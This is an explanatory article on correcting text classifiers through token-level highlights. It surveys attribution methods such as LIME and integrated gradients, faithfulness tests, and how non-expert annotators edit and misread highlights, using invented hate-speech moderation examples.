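# Correcting Language Models Through Highlighted Words: Token-Level Explanations as a Channel for Non-Expert Feedback

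## What it means to correct a model through highlighted words

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as hateful or harmless. Developers can pair it with a display that colours the words that mattered most to a decision. Researchers call this display a highlight, or a token-level explanation. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text. In explanation-based human debugging, a person marks the coloured words that should not have counted, and software uses the marks to change the model. Much of the method's appeal is that the person needs no training in machine learning.

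In an invented example, a hate-speech classifier flags the sentence "My Muslim neighbours run the bakery", with the word "Muslim" highlighted. An annotator can see at a glance that the sentence insults no one, and marks the word as irrelevant.

Commercial products have made this mistake. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five services that websites use to screen comments, with tests run in 2024. They read a sample of the harmless texts that the services had flagged, with a score shown for each word. One of the categories they used to code these texts was for neutral sentences in which only the name of a group stood out. It made up 27% of the codes for Microsoft's false alarms, 20% for Amazon's and 6% for Perspective's, a service from a Google subsidiary.

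By September 2026 the pattern had changed, at least in the four large language models that Wang and Song (2026) tested as classifiers in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. When only the name of the group changed in 421 sentence templates, most of the differences between groups in false alarms disappeared. However, only 96 of the templates were harmless sentences, and GLM-5.3-Flash still had an excess of 3.6 percentage points in false alarms on statements about Black people. The main remaining error was missed hate speech. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. All four models came from developers based in China and the templates were in English, so these results may not hold for every current model. Still, the bakery sentence is an example of the older and better-studied bug.

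### Why a corrected reason carries more than a corrected label

If the annotator had only changed the label from hateful to harmless, the correction would not have shown which of the sentence's six words caused the mistake. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, because many features of a text could be responsible for the right answer and a learning algorithm needs a lot of data to work out which ones are.

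An example with invented numbers shows the problem. The simplest classifier stores a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words present to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of hate, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the weights are 2.0 for "Muslim", −0.2 for "neighbours", −0.3 for "bakery" and zero for the other three words, the score is 1.5 and *p* is 0.82, so the classifier flags the sentence.

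A moderator then relabels the sentence as harmless, and the developer runs one training step on it. The standard update changes the weight of every word in the sentence by the same amount, the learning rate times the error. With an invented learning rate of 0.5, that amount is 0.5 × (0 − 0.82) = −0.41, so "The" loses as much weight as "Muslim". The score drops to about −0.95 and *p* to 0.28, and the sentence passes. But "Muslim" still has a weight of 1.59. A new sentence in which it is the only word with a weight gets *p* = 0.83, barely down from 0.88 before the correction. If the developer had instead followed the annotator's mark and set the weight of "Muslim" to zero, the new sentence would get *p* = 0.5, which means no evidence either way.

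Labels alone would eventually teach a model that the word "Muslim" does not make a sentence toxic, given enough harmless sentences that contain the word and differ in everything else. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier work in which researchers added non-toxic comments mentioning particular groups to improve the balance of the training data. Someone has to know in advance which words need balancing, and a highlight can identify them.

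Zaidan and colleagues measured how much highlighted reasons help a classifier label film reviews. One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that supported each positive or negative label. They called these phrases rationales, and trained the classifier to be less confident about a review when its rationales were removed. With 1,600 training reviews, using rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 91.7% when only half of those reviews had rationales.

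Three of the four annotators who were timed took roughly twice as long to label a review and highlight a rationale as to label it alone, and the fourth took about four and a half times as long. At the twofold pace, 800 reviews with rationales took about as much work as 1,600 without them, and training on the 800 gave slightly higher accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). The test set held only 200 reviews, so the gap is too small to show that rationales are better, but the result suggests that adding a rationale helped roughly as much as labelling a second review.

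These rationales differ from the mark on the bakery sentence, though, because Zaidan's annotators highlighted evidence for the correct label and never saw what a model had relied on. It is hard to say what they would have highlighted in "My Muslim neighbours run the bakery", since no particular word makes it harmless. For a sentence like this one, striking out a word that a trained model used wrongly seems easier than highlighting evidence for the correct label.

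### The three-step loop

In their survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) divide the procedure into three steps. The system explains the model to people, they inspect the explanation and give feedback, and the developer's software uses the feedback to update the model. The loop can run once or repeat. Repeating it lets people deal with the worst faults first, then look for finer ones in the updated model's explanations. In a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, crowdworkers struck out words over three rounds.

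Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use Adebayo and colleagues' definition of a bug, which covers any contamination of the learning or prediction process that makes a model produce incorrect predictions or learn associations that cause errors. A model can therefore have a bug even when its answer is right. After the relabelling above, for example, the invented classifier gets the bakery sentence right but still has the bug. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also require debugging to include the repair, so their survey excludes work that exposes faults without fixing them.

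The highlight on the bakery sentence is a local explanation because it covers one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Hartmann and colleagues built a global explanation by averaging word scores across many misclassified texts. For harmless texts from one dataset that OpenAI's service had flagged, the five highest-ranked words were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". An annotator can see from this list that "Muslim" causes errors in general, which a single sentence cannot show. But the list leaves out the sentences, so the annotator cannot tell an innocent use of "kill" from a threat. Local explanations include the sentence, but somebody has to read them one by one.

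The model developer trains the model and organizes the debugging, while the feedback provider looks at the model's explanations and responds to them. One person can fill both roles, and often does when developers check their own work. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a model that classifies medical records, where developers who lack medical knowledge may ask doctors for feedback. After a product is released, its users can also provide feedback. For example, someone whose email program suggests folders could correct both the suggestions and the reasons for them, and a routine that the developers wrote beforehand would update the model.

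A "non-expert" may lack training in machine learning or knowledge of the subject. A doctor, for example, may know nothing about machine learning but a great deal about medical records. Lack of machine-learning training is the smaller obstacle to marking words. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators highlighted plain text and didn't need to know which features the classifier used. Lack of subject knowledge is harder to overcome. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) repeat the warning that a person who can assign the correct label may still be unable to give a valid reason for it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider tasks such as spotting fake reviews unsuitable for lay feedback because lay people are bad at them.

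Hate speech falls somewhere in between. The bakery sentence needs no special knowledge, but a slur that members of a group have reclaimed may look like abuse to an outsider. The researchers who coded the false alarms in the 2024 audit shared a codebook and could see the word scores, yet they reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure excludes the texts on which one of them was unsure.

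### Spurious correlations, and tests that reveal them

The bug in the bakery example is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. Such patterns can be strong. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word "gay" in a dataset from Dixon and colleagues are toxic, so a rule that flagged every comment with the word would be right more often than wrong on that data. People who hate a group write about it, so a classifier trained on their comments learns to associate the group's name, as well as the insults, with toxicity.

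Spurious correlations need not involve people. Five of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts sorted by topic. Some punctuation marks appear more often in one topic than in others because of the writers' habits, so a classifier can predict the topic from the punctuation.

An ordinary test will not reveal this problem, because developers usually test on a set-aside part of their own data. In such an in-distribution test, the texts come from the same source as the training texts, so the shortcut works as well as it did in training. The film-review result was of this type, since the test reviews came from the same collection. An out-of-distribution test uses texts from another source, such as a neighbourhood forum where Muslims mostly discuss parking. There the shortcut fails and the score drops. A successful repair may therefore look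 like a failure on the original test, because it removes a clue that helped the classifier answer correctly. A method can achieve one aim without advancing another. Hartmann and Sonntag accordingly distinguish several aims that researchers have had in collecting human reasons, including saving annotators' labour, doing better on data from elsewhere, and reducing bias.

The choice of measure also matters. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, recall is the share of true items that are flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Hartmann and colleagues report a case that shows why one number is not enough. Google's service received 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, and flagged 385. Only 200 of the texts were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were correct and recall was at least 92.5%. Precision was between 48%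 and 52%, about the same as flagging texts at random. F1 was between 63% and 68%, so a reader who saw only that figure might think the service was mediocre and not realize that it had flagged nearly everything.

### What researchers had tested by 2021

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni started from a few central papers, followed citations in both directions, and checked 234 more papers from a keyword search. Fifteen studies met their criteria, and a tally of their table shows roughly how narrow this base was.

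| Aspect | Number of studies, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Task | Text classification 13 (one of which also covered questions about images); questions about tables 1; inference between two sentences 1 |
| Model | Naive Bayes 5; logistic regression 4; support vector machine 1; neural models without a pre-trained language model 3; pre-trained language models 2 |
| Explanations | Local only 10; local and global 3; global only 2 |
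| Feedback | Marks or scores on words 7; other kinds only 8 |
| Who gave it | Selected participants 7; crowdworkers 3; simulation 4; not reported 1 |

Text classification dominates partly because lay people find it easy to judge keywords. Seven studies used marks or scores on words as feedback, six with people and one with simulated feedback. All seven used naive Bayes, logistic regression or a support vector machine, older methods that, in these studies, worked from the words present in a text, much like the invented classifier above. The two studies with pre-trained language models, the family that includes today's systems, collected other kinds of feedback. In one, participants with a background in machine learning or language processing scored training examples. In the other, people wrote out structured reasoning, which takes more expertise than marking a word. So none of the 15 studies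 had people without machine-learning training repair a pre-trained language model by marking words.

Four of the 15 studies used simulated feedback. In the only one that simulated word marks, Teso and Kersting used a statistical procedure, instead of a person, to respond to the model's explanations by selecting 20% of the input words as relevant. Simulated feedback is quick and inexpensive to produce, and it contains none of the errors people make when they are bored or misread the screen. All 15 studies used English data, and ten worked on faults that were already present in their datasets. The survey repeats a complaint from Lakkaraju and colleagues that many of these faults were too easy, since a developer could remove them by deleting punctuation or names before training. Deleting words would be a bad way to fix the bakery bug, because a classifier that never sees the word "Muslim" will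 also have trouble recognizing hatred of Muslims.

In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues collected rationales from people who marked text with no model to respond to. Kulesza, Wong and colleagues started from the model instead, arguing in *Fixing the program my computer learned* (2009) that what a machine learns from a user's behaviour is in effect a program, which the user may need to debug. Kulesza and other collaborators developed this idea as explanatory debugging, in systems that let people without machine-learning training adjust the words behind a prediction. The 2016 experiment brought in crowdworkers, and the two 2021 studies brought in pre-trained language models. Open platforms followed. XMD (2022) retrains a model so that its highlights match people's edits, and IFAN (2023) stores the edits in adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a model whose other weights stay fixed.

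## How the highlights are computed and which examples people see

A classifier that stores one weight per word can display those weights as its highlights. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, instead turn each token into a vector, a row of numbers, and mix the vectors over many layers. Software therefore has to estimate how much each token mattered, and this estimate is called the token's attribution score. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for computing these scores, sorts the methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the text and measure the effect on the output, while gradient methods calculate how the output responds to very small changes in the input.

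### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest perturbation method removes a word and measures how far the output falls. If *f*(*x*) is the model's probability of a class for the text *x*, the score of word *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

Suppose a transformer gives "My Muslim neighbours run the bakery" a 0.80 probability of hate, and 0.15 when "Muslim" is deleted. The deletion score of "Muslim" is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. If the probability without "bakery" is 0.78, that word scores 0.02. A word's score is negative if deleting it raises the probability of hate.

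A six-word sentence takes seven runs of the model, and the software needs no access to the model's internals. However, someone must choose what replaces each removed word. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) use a neutral placeholder token in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, and they note that the method depends on choices like this one.

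The method misses both words when two words carry the same signal. Suppose the model gives the sentence "My Muslim neighbours run the halal bakery" 0.80 if it contains at least one of "Muslim" and "halal", and 0.15 if it contains neither. Deleting either word alone leaves the output at 0.80, so each word's score is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. The annotator sees a flagged sentence with nothing highlighted.

### LIME: many random deletions and a linear fit

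Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that removes several words at once. They called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software makes many copies of the text with random sets of words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula *g*, which adds up one weight for each word present, to the model's outputs. LIME looks for the weights that minimize

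Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where the sum runs over the copies *z*, and *z*′ records which words each copy kept. The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) makes a copy count for less the greater its distance *D* from the original text, and σ sets how quickly its influence fades. A limit of *K* words with non-zero weights keeps the result short enough to read. Those weights are the attribution scores.

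If the other words in the halal sentence have no effect, only four combinations matter. Giving these four equal influence produces a weight of 0.325 for both "Muslim" and "halal".

| Words kept | Model's output | LIME's linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| "Muslim" only | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| "halal" only | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.31 |

So LIME highlights both words, whereas deleting one word at a time highlights neither. However, the formula fits every row badly, because a sum of weights cannot express "either word is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful, and suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user. The scores also depend on settings that an annotator never sees. For example, each word's score drops from 0.325 to 0.22 if copies without one of the two words count half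 as much as the full sentence and copies without both count a quarter as much.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any text, so the correct words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often had no effect. LIME takes more computation, since these tests used 15,000 copies of each text. With too few copies, the highlight can vary noticeably from one run to the next, as Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues point out.

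### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input number changes. Plain gradients can miss an important word, because a model that is already certain may barely react to a small change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for raising the output.

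Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x*′ that stands for an empty text, usually with zeros in place of every word vector. It moves from there to the real text in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the model's output, *x*ᵢ is one number in a word's vector, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value. The software needs access to the model's internals, which the operator of a commercial service may not give.

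The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. If the halal sentence gets 0.80 and the baseline gets 0.05, the scores total 0.75, so the highlight cannot be blank the way it was with single deletions.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley method, from economics, adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages each input's effect, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution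 methods, estimates Shapley values.

They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to meet a set of mathematical requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved that it is the only such method under each of four other sets of requirements. These proofs don't show whether a person looking for bugs needs a method that meets any of the requirements.

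### From scores to colours and word lists

The display usually shows the sign of a score as a colour and its size as the strength of that colour. Sundararajan and colleagues used red for words that pushed towards the predicted class, blue for words that pushed against it, and grey for the rest. One of their models sorted questions by the type of answer they needed. The colours showed that the model treated "charles", in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. Someone who knows nothing about gradients can see that this is a mistake.

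A threshold determines how many words are highlighted. If three words score 0.65, 0.12 and 0.08, a threshold of 0.10 highlights two of them and a threshold of 0.20 highlights only one. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues tried several list lengths on medical abstracts. Lists of 5 or 10 tokens overemphasized a few dominant terms, while lists of 50 or 100 filled up with function words, so the team chose 20.

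Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose when token scores are thresholded, though they used DNA sequences instead of text. They trained a network to score each token between 0 and 1, and used the scores to scale down the less important parts of the classifier's input. On the broadest of three classification tasks, balanced accuracy was 98.39% with the full range of scores and 76.42% after they rounded every score to 0 or 1. The intermediate scores evidently affected accuracy, and a display with only "highlighted" and "not highlighted" discards them.

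Word boundaries cause another problem because transformers often split rare words into pieces. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that, in hate speech that mixes languages, gradient-based methods often marked fragments of words, while LIME scored whole words but often missed parts of compound slurs. Before striking out a fragment, an annotator needs to know which other words contain it.

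*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of models for detecting signs of dementia in transcripts, ranks the words in its global list by mean score and prints each word's frequency alongside. The frequency matters because a surname that appears once with a score of 0.65 has a higher mean than "Muslim" with an average of 0.30 over 200 texts. A word that pushes towards hate in some texts and away from it in others may also drop off the list, because its positive and negative scores can cancel out. Ribeiro and colleagues instead take the square root of the sum of a word's absolute scores. This gives the surname 0.8 and "Muslim" 7.7, but it hides which way each word pushed.

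### Which examples people see

People have limited patience for reading highlighted texts one by one. Suppose that 50 out of 10,000 comments are harmless ones that mention Muslims. A random sample of ten has only about a 5% chance of including any of them, so most annotators would never see the bakery bug.

Ribeiro and colleagues address this by picking texts whose explanations overlap as little as possible. They first compute a global importance *I*ⱼ for each word *j*, using the square-root formula. The coverage of a set of texts is the sum of *I*ⱼ over the words in at least one of the set's explanations. The software repeatedly adds the text that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number a person is willing to read. After it picks a text with "Muslim" highlighted, a second text with the same highlight would not raise coverage, but one with "gay" highlighted would. This procedure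 always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

They tested the selection in their crowdworker experiment, with ten texts in each round. People who saw texts chosen for coverage removed an average of 200 words by the end, compared with 157 for people who saw random texts, and their classifiers did better on web pages from outside the training data. The model was a support vector machine, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to transformers. The selection also depends on the highlights, so if LIME misses a word in every text, the software won't pick texts for containing it.

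Other researchers have shown people only the model's mistakes. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list two studies that explained incorrect predictions on held-out data. This suits fixing known errors, but it overlooks shortcuts that produce right answers. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Such a word rarely causes an error in data from the same source, so a person who reviewed only errors would probably miss it.

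Active learning, which Teso and Kersting used in their simulated study, picks the unlabelled texts expected to improve the model most. These are often the texts the model is least certain about. People would then see a borderline comment scored 0.50 before the bakery sentence scored 0.80, and they might never see a false alarm scored 0.99, even though confident mistakes can point to the strongest spurious correlations.

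Showing only a global explanation avoids having to choose which texts to show, but it can miss subtler bugs. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that their global-only system worked better on gender bias in abuse detection than on the less obvious differences between reviews of different products. As a middle course, they suggest explaining a group of predictions together, such as all the false alarms for one class. Hartmann and colleagues' word list from misclassified texts is an explanation of this type. As of 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that had used such an explanation to repair a model.

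### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion tests

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating the two as the same. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. Sun adds in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures from users.

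The most useful highlights for debugging are faithful to the model but implausible to a person. The annotator recognizes the bug because "Muslim" is an absurd reason to call the bakery sentence hateful. Software that made the highlight look more sensible without changing the model would make the bug harder to find.

Because nobody has a list of a transformer's true reasons, researchers test faithfulness indirectly by deleting words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, use two measures:

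comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Here *m* is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text, and *r* is the set of highlighted words. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should lower the probability. It also has low sufficiency, because those words alone should produce nearly the same probability as the full text. If "Muslim" is the only highlighted word, comprehensiveness is 0.65, the same as its deletion score. If the model gives 0.77 to the word on its own, sufficiency is 0.03. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid relying on one threshold.

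Their results show that a more plausible highlight can be less faithful. On film reviews, attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each token, matched human rationales better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). An annotator would probably have preferred the attention highlights, even though they were less faithful. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored higher on both measures.

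These tests remove words from a text, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a model's score may drop simply because the resulting text is unlike anything in the training data. Developers can also game the tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a routine that recognizes the cut-up test inputs and changes the model's answers to them. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2. A high score therefore means little if the developer had a reason to optimize for it.

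### How far the methods agree on transformers

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared five methods on DeBERTa-v3, a transformer with about 400 million parameters, which they used to sort medical abstracts by type of disease. For each pair of methods, they took the top 20 tokens from each and divided the number shared by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average was 0.27, equivalent to eight or nine shared tokens. LIME and SHAP scored 0.53 on one abstract, while LIME and single-token deletion scored 0.036 on another, or roughly one shared token. The study examined only five abstracts, one per disease category, which is too few to support the researchers' conclusion that methods agree more where the model is more accurate.

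Other comparisons from 2026 also found limited agreement. *Behind the [MASK]* reports a rank correlation of 0.36 between integrated gradients and a version of SHAP on a dementia classifier. SHAP's score pointed in the same direction for only 11 of the 20 words that integrated gradients ranked highest, although both methods picked out the same broad types of evidence. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* found that gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than with LIME on hate-speech classifiers. An annotator's edits could therefore depend on which method the developer installed.

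Disagreement alone does not show that any of these methods is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share, among other things, the same baseline and the same way of altering the text. Otherwise they measure different quantities and need not match. In the halal sentence, the deletion score of 0 and the LIME score of 0.325 are both correct measurements of different quantities. LIME's score is more useful for finding bugs, though, because a score of 0 hides both words.

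Recent tests offer some guidance on which method to use. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP beat single-word deletion on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Overlapping signals between words may partly explain this, but the tests also remove several words at once, which favors methods that do the same. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that methods using only attention weights performed notably worse than others on text classification. These results all concern a single decision about a text, and a chatbot's long answer is harder to explain.

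An annotator normally sees one highlight, from one method, and assumes it shows the model's reason. Suppose it colours "neighbours" when the model relied on "Muslim". The annotator strikes out "neighbours" and the software removes that word's influence, but the probability of hate stays at 0.80 because the model wasn't relying on that word. An unfaithful highlight can also hide a bug. In a real threat against Muslims, colour on the violent verb would look right, and the annotator would move on even if the group's name alone had triggered the flag. People misread faithful highlights too, but an unfaithful one would mislead even a careful reader. A developer can catch some of these errors by deleting the marked words and running the model again before changing anything. The developer has to delete all the marked words at once, because removing "Muslim" or "halal" alone would leave the halal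 sentence at 0.80.

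## What annotators can express through highlights and what they misread

Even when a highlight is faithful, the annotator has to turn an objection into an edit. An annotator who objects to the flag on the bakery sentence might think that a group's name is never evidence of hate, or that it matters only next to an insult, and these views call for different edits. The table lists the main kinds of edit, several of which come from the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed.

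| Edit | Example | What the model can learn | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | Strike out "Muslim" in the bakery sentence | This word is not a reason for the label | Ordinary reading and some knowledge of the subject |
| Add a word | Mark "vermin" in a missed insult | This word should have counted | Noticing a word that has no colour |
| Change a weight | Lower the score of "Muslim" from 0.65 to 0.10 | How much the word should count | A feel for the model's scale |
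| Apply the edit to one text | Strike out "Muslim" here only | The word is irrelevant here | Understanding this sentence |
| Apply the edit to all texts | Strike out "Muslim" everywhere | The word is always irrelevant | Foreseeing how other people will use the word |
| Correct the label | Change "hateful" to "harmless" | The answer was wrong | Being able to do the task |
| State a rule | "A group's name counts only beside an insult" | How words work together | Writing a condition that software can apply |

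Annotators can easily overlook how far an edit reaches. In a classifier with one weight per word, an annotator who lowers a weight after reading one sentence changes the score of every other text containing that word. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing the new results immediately and letting people undo the change. Limiting the edit to one text avoids unintended changes to other texts, but then the software has to work out which of them the correction should cover.

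### What a mark on a word leaves out

A highlight can show only how much the words in a text matter. Hartmann and Sonntag point out that it cannot convey knowledge about the world or explain what causes what. In one of their examples, from a dataset about whether two sentences contradict each other, one sentence describes a blond child and the other describes the child as having brown hair. Highlighting "blond" and "brown" identifies the evidence, but the reader still has to know that a blond child does not have brown hair.

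Negation causes trouble because it can reverse the meaning in either direction:

- "My Muslim neighbours are welcome here" is harmless.
- "My Muslim neighbours are not welcome here" is hateful.
- "My Muslim neighbours are a problem here" is hateful.
- "My Muslim neighbours are not a problem here" is harmless.

A classifier that adds up word weights needs a positive weight for "not" to pass "welcome" and flag "not welcome", but a negative weight to flag "a problem" and pass "not a problem". Whatever weight the annotator gives "not", the classifier will get at least one of these phrases wrong. A transformer can handle all four because it processes words in context, but a mark on "not" still doesn't show which word "not" reverses.

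Some phrases also mean more than their separate words. "My Muslim neighbours should go back where they came from" is hostile, but "My Muslim neighbours should go back to the bakery" is harmless. If an annotator marks "go" and "back" as evidence of hate in the first sentence, the model may become more likely to flag the second.

Marking a whole phrase would help here. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group the words of a prompt to a large language model and gives each group one score. Ten people used it to make explanations, which four specialists preferred to the output of two automatic methods 64% of the time. However, the four users without machine-learning experience rated the tool 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while the six with experience rated it 5.0. The study didn't use the phrases to repair a model, so it doesn't show whether phrase-level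 edits would work better than word-level edits.

Quotation is harder to handle. In "A man shouted 'Muslims out' at my neighbours in the bakery", the writer is reporting abuse. If the classifier flags the sentence because of "Muslims out", the annotator cannot strike out those words without implying that they are harmless when shouted. A sarcastic sentence may contain no suitable word to mark. "Lovely, more Muslim neighbours for the bakery" could be an insult, but "lovely" would be a poor sign of hate in most other texts.

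Sometimes the evidence lies outside the text. "They run the bakery now" could be gossip or a complaint about Muslims, depending on the post it answers. The annotator may have read that post, but no word in the reply conveys what the post said. Missing words can also confuse people reading an explanation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that some participants in a 2009 study by Stumpf and colleagues did not understand why the absence of certain words could increase a classifier's confidence.

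The bakery sentence needs a correction that applies only in some contexts. "Muslim" is irrelevant there, but in "Keep Muslims out of the bakery" the group's name is part of what makes the sentence hateful. An annotator can mark both sentences correctly by striking out the name in the first and keeping it in the second. But the marks don't include the condition that separates the two cases, so the model has to infer it from many such examples.

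Written explanations could express most of these distinctions, and Hartmann and Sonntag note that researchers generally assume such explanations suit tasks that need complex reasoning. But the one direct comparison they cite found similar results from highlights and written explanations. They suggest this may be because the dataset's instructions encouraged annotators to reuse the highlighted words in their explanations.

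### What people offer when they can say anything

Stumpf and colleagues let people comment freely on a naive Bayes classifier that sorted emails. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, the suggestions included adding and removing words, changing weights and combining features. People drew mainly on common sense and their knowledge of English, which is encouraging for a method that relies on non-experts.

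Ghai and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, counted the kinds of comment people left on a classifier's predictions. The classifier used census data instead of text to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve crowdworkers each judged 40 predictions, with a bar chart showing the five features that most influenced each prediction. The workers left 258 comments, of which about 142 contained usable feedback. The most common request was to change a feature's weight, with 81 comments. Another 28 were requests to remove a feature, add one or reverse its direction, and 10 were about how features combined.

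The median comment on weights addressed one feature, and only one participant asked for a feature missing from the chart. People seem to react to what an explanation shows them, so annotators working from highlights may add words much less often than they remove them. That would help correct false alarms, such as the bakery sentence, more than missed hate speech, the main error that Wang and Song found in 2026. To correct a missed insult, an annotator often has to point to a word that the model ignored.

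Twelve other participants saw the predictions without explanations, and most of their comments were about the person's job. Those who saw the chart commented on a wider range of features, often because something surprised them, such as divorce making a high-income prediction more likely. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude from this study that people focus on the few features that differ most from their expectations and ignore the rest.

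Ghai and colleagues also conclude that lay people are poor at correcting weights numerically, even though weights were the most common subject of comments. The comments they quote give a direction without an amount, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Some participants commented on the same feature across successive records, as if they had a suitable range in mind. Buttons for "more" and "less" might therefore work better than a number box, especially if people can see the result and press again.

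The explanations also influenced whether people accepted the prediction. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the explanation too helped people who had done well in the practice round label more accurately, but it made those who had done badly more likely to agree with wrong predictions. These groups were tiny, and the researchers found no significant harm to the retrained models. Still, an annotator who doesn't know the subject may treat a highlight as an argument for the model's answer.

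### How people misread the colours

People can also misjudge how much a coloured word mattered. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from English online reviews. They coloured the words at random and asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

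Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, as it should. But after controlling for colour, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. One likely reason for the rise is that a longer word fills a larger coloured box. In the bakery sentence, "Muslim" would tend to look more important than "run" even if both had the same colour.

Length also distorted ratings in a German version with 25 participants and in an English study with 60 participants that used integrated gradients instead of random colours. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings in both studies with random colours.

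In the first English study, people gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that they confused a word's importance to the model with the importance they would have given it themselves. One participant rated a full stop at 3 despite its red colour, because they found it hard to see why it would be important. This mistake is a problem for debugging because punctuation was one of the shortcuts in 20 Newsgroups, and an annotator who doubts that a full stop could matter may never strike it out.

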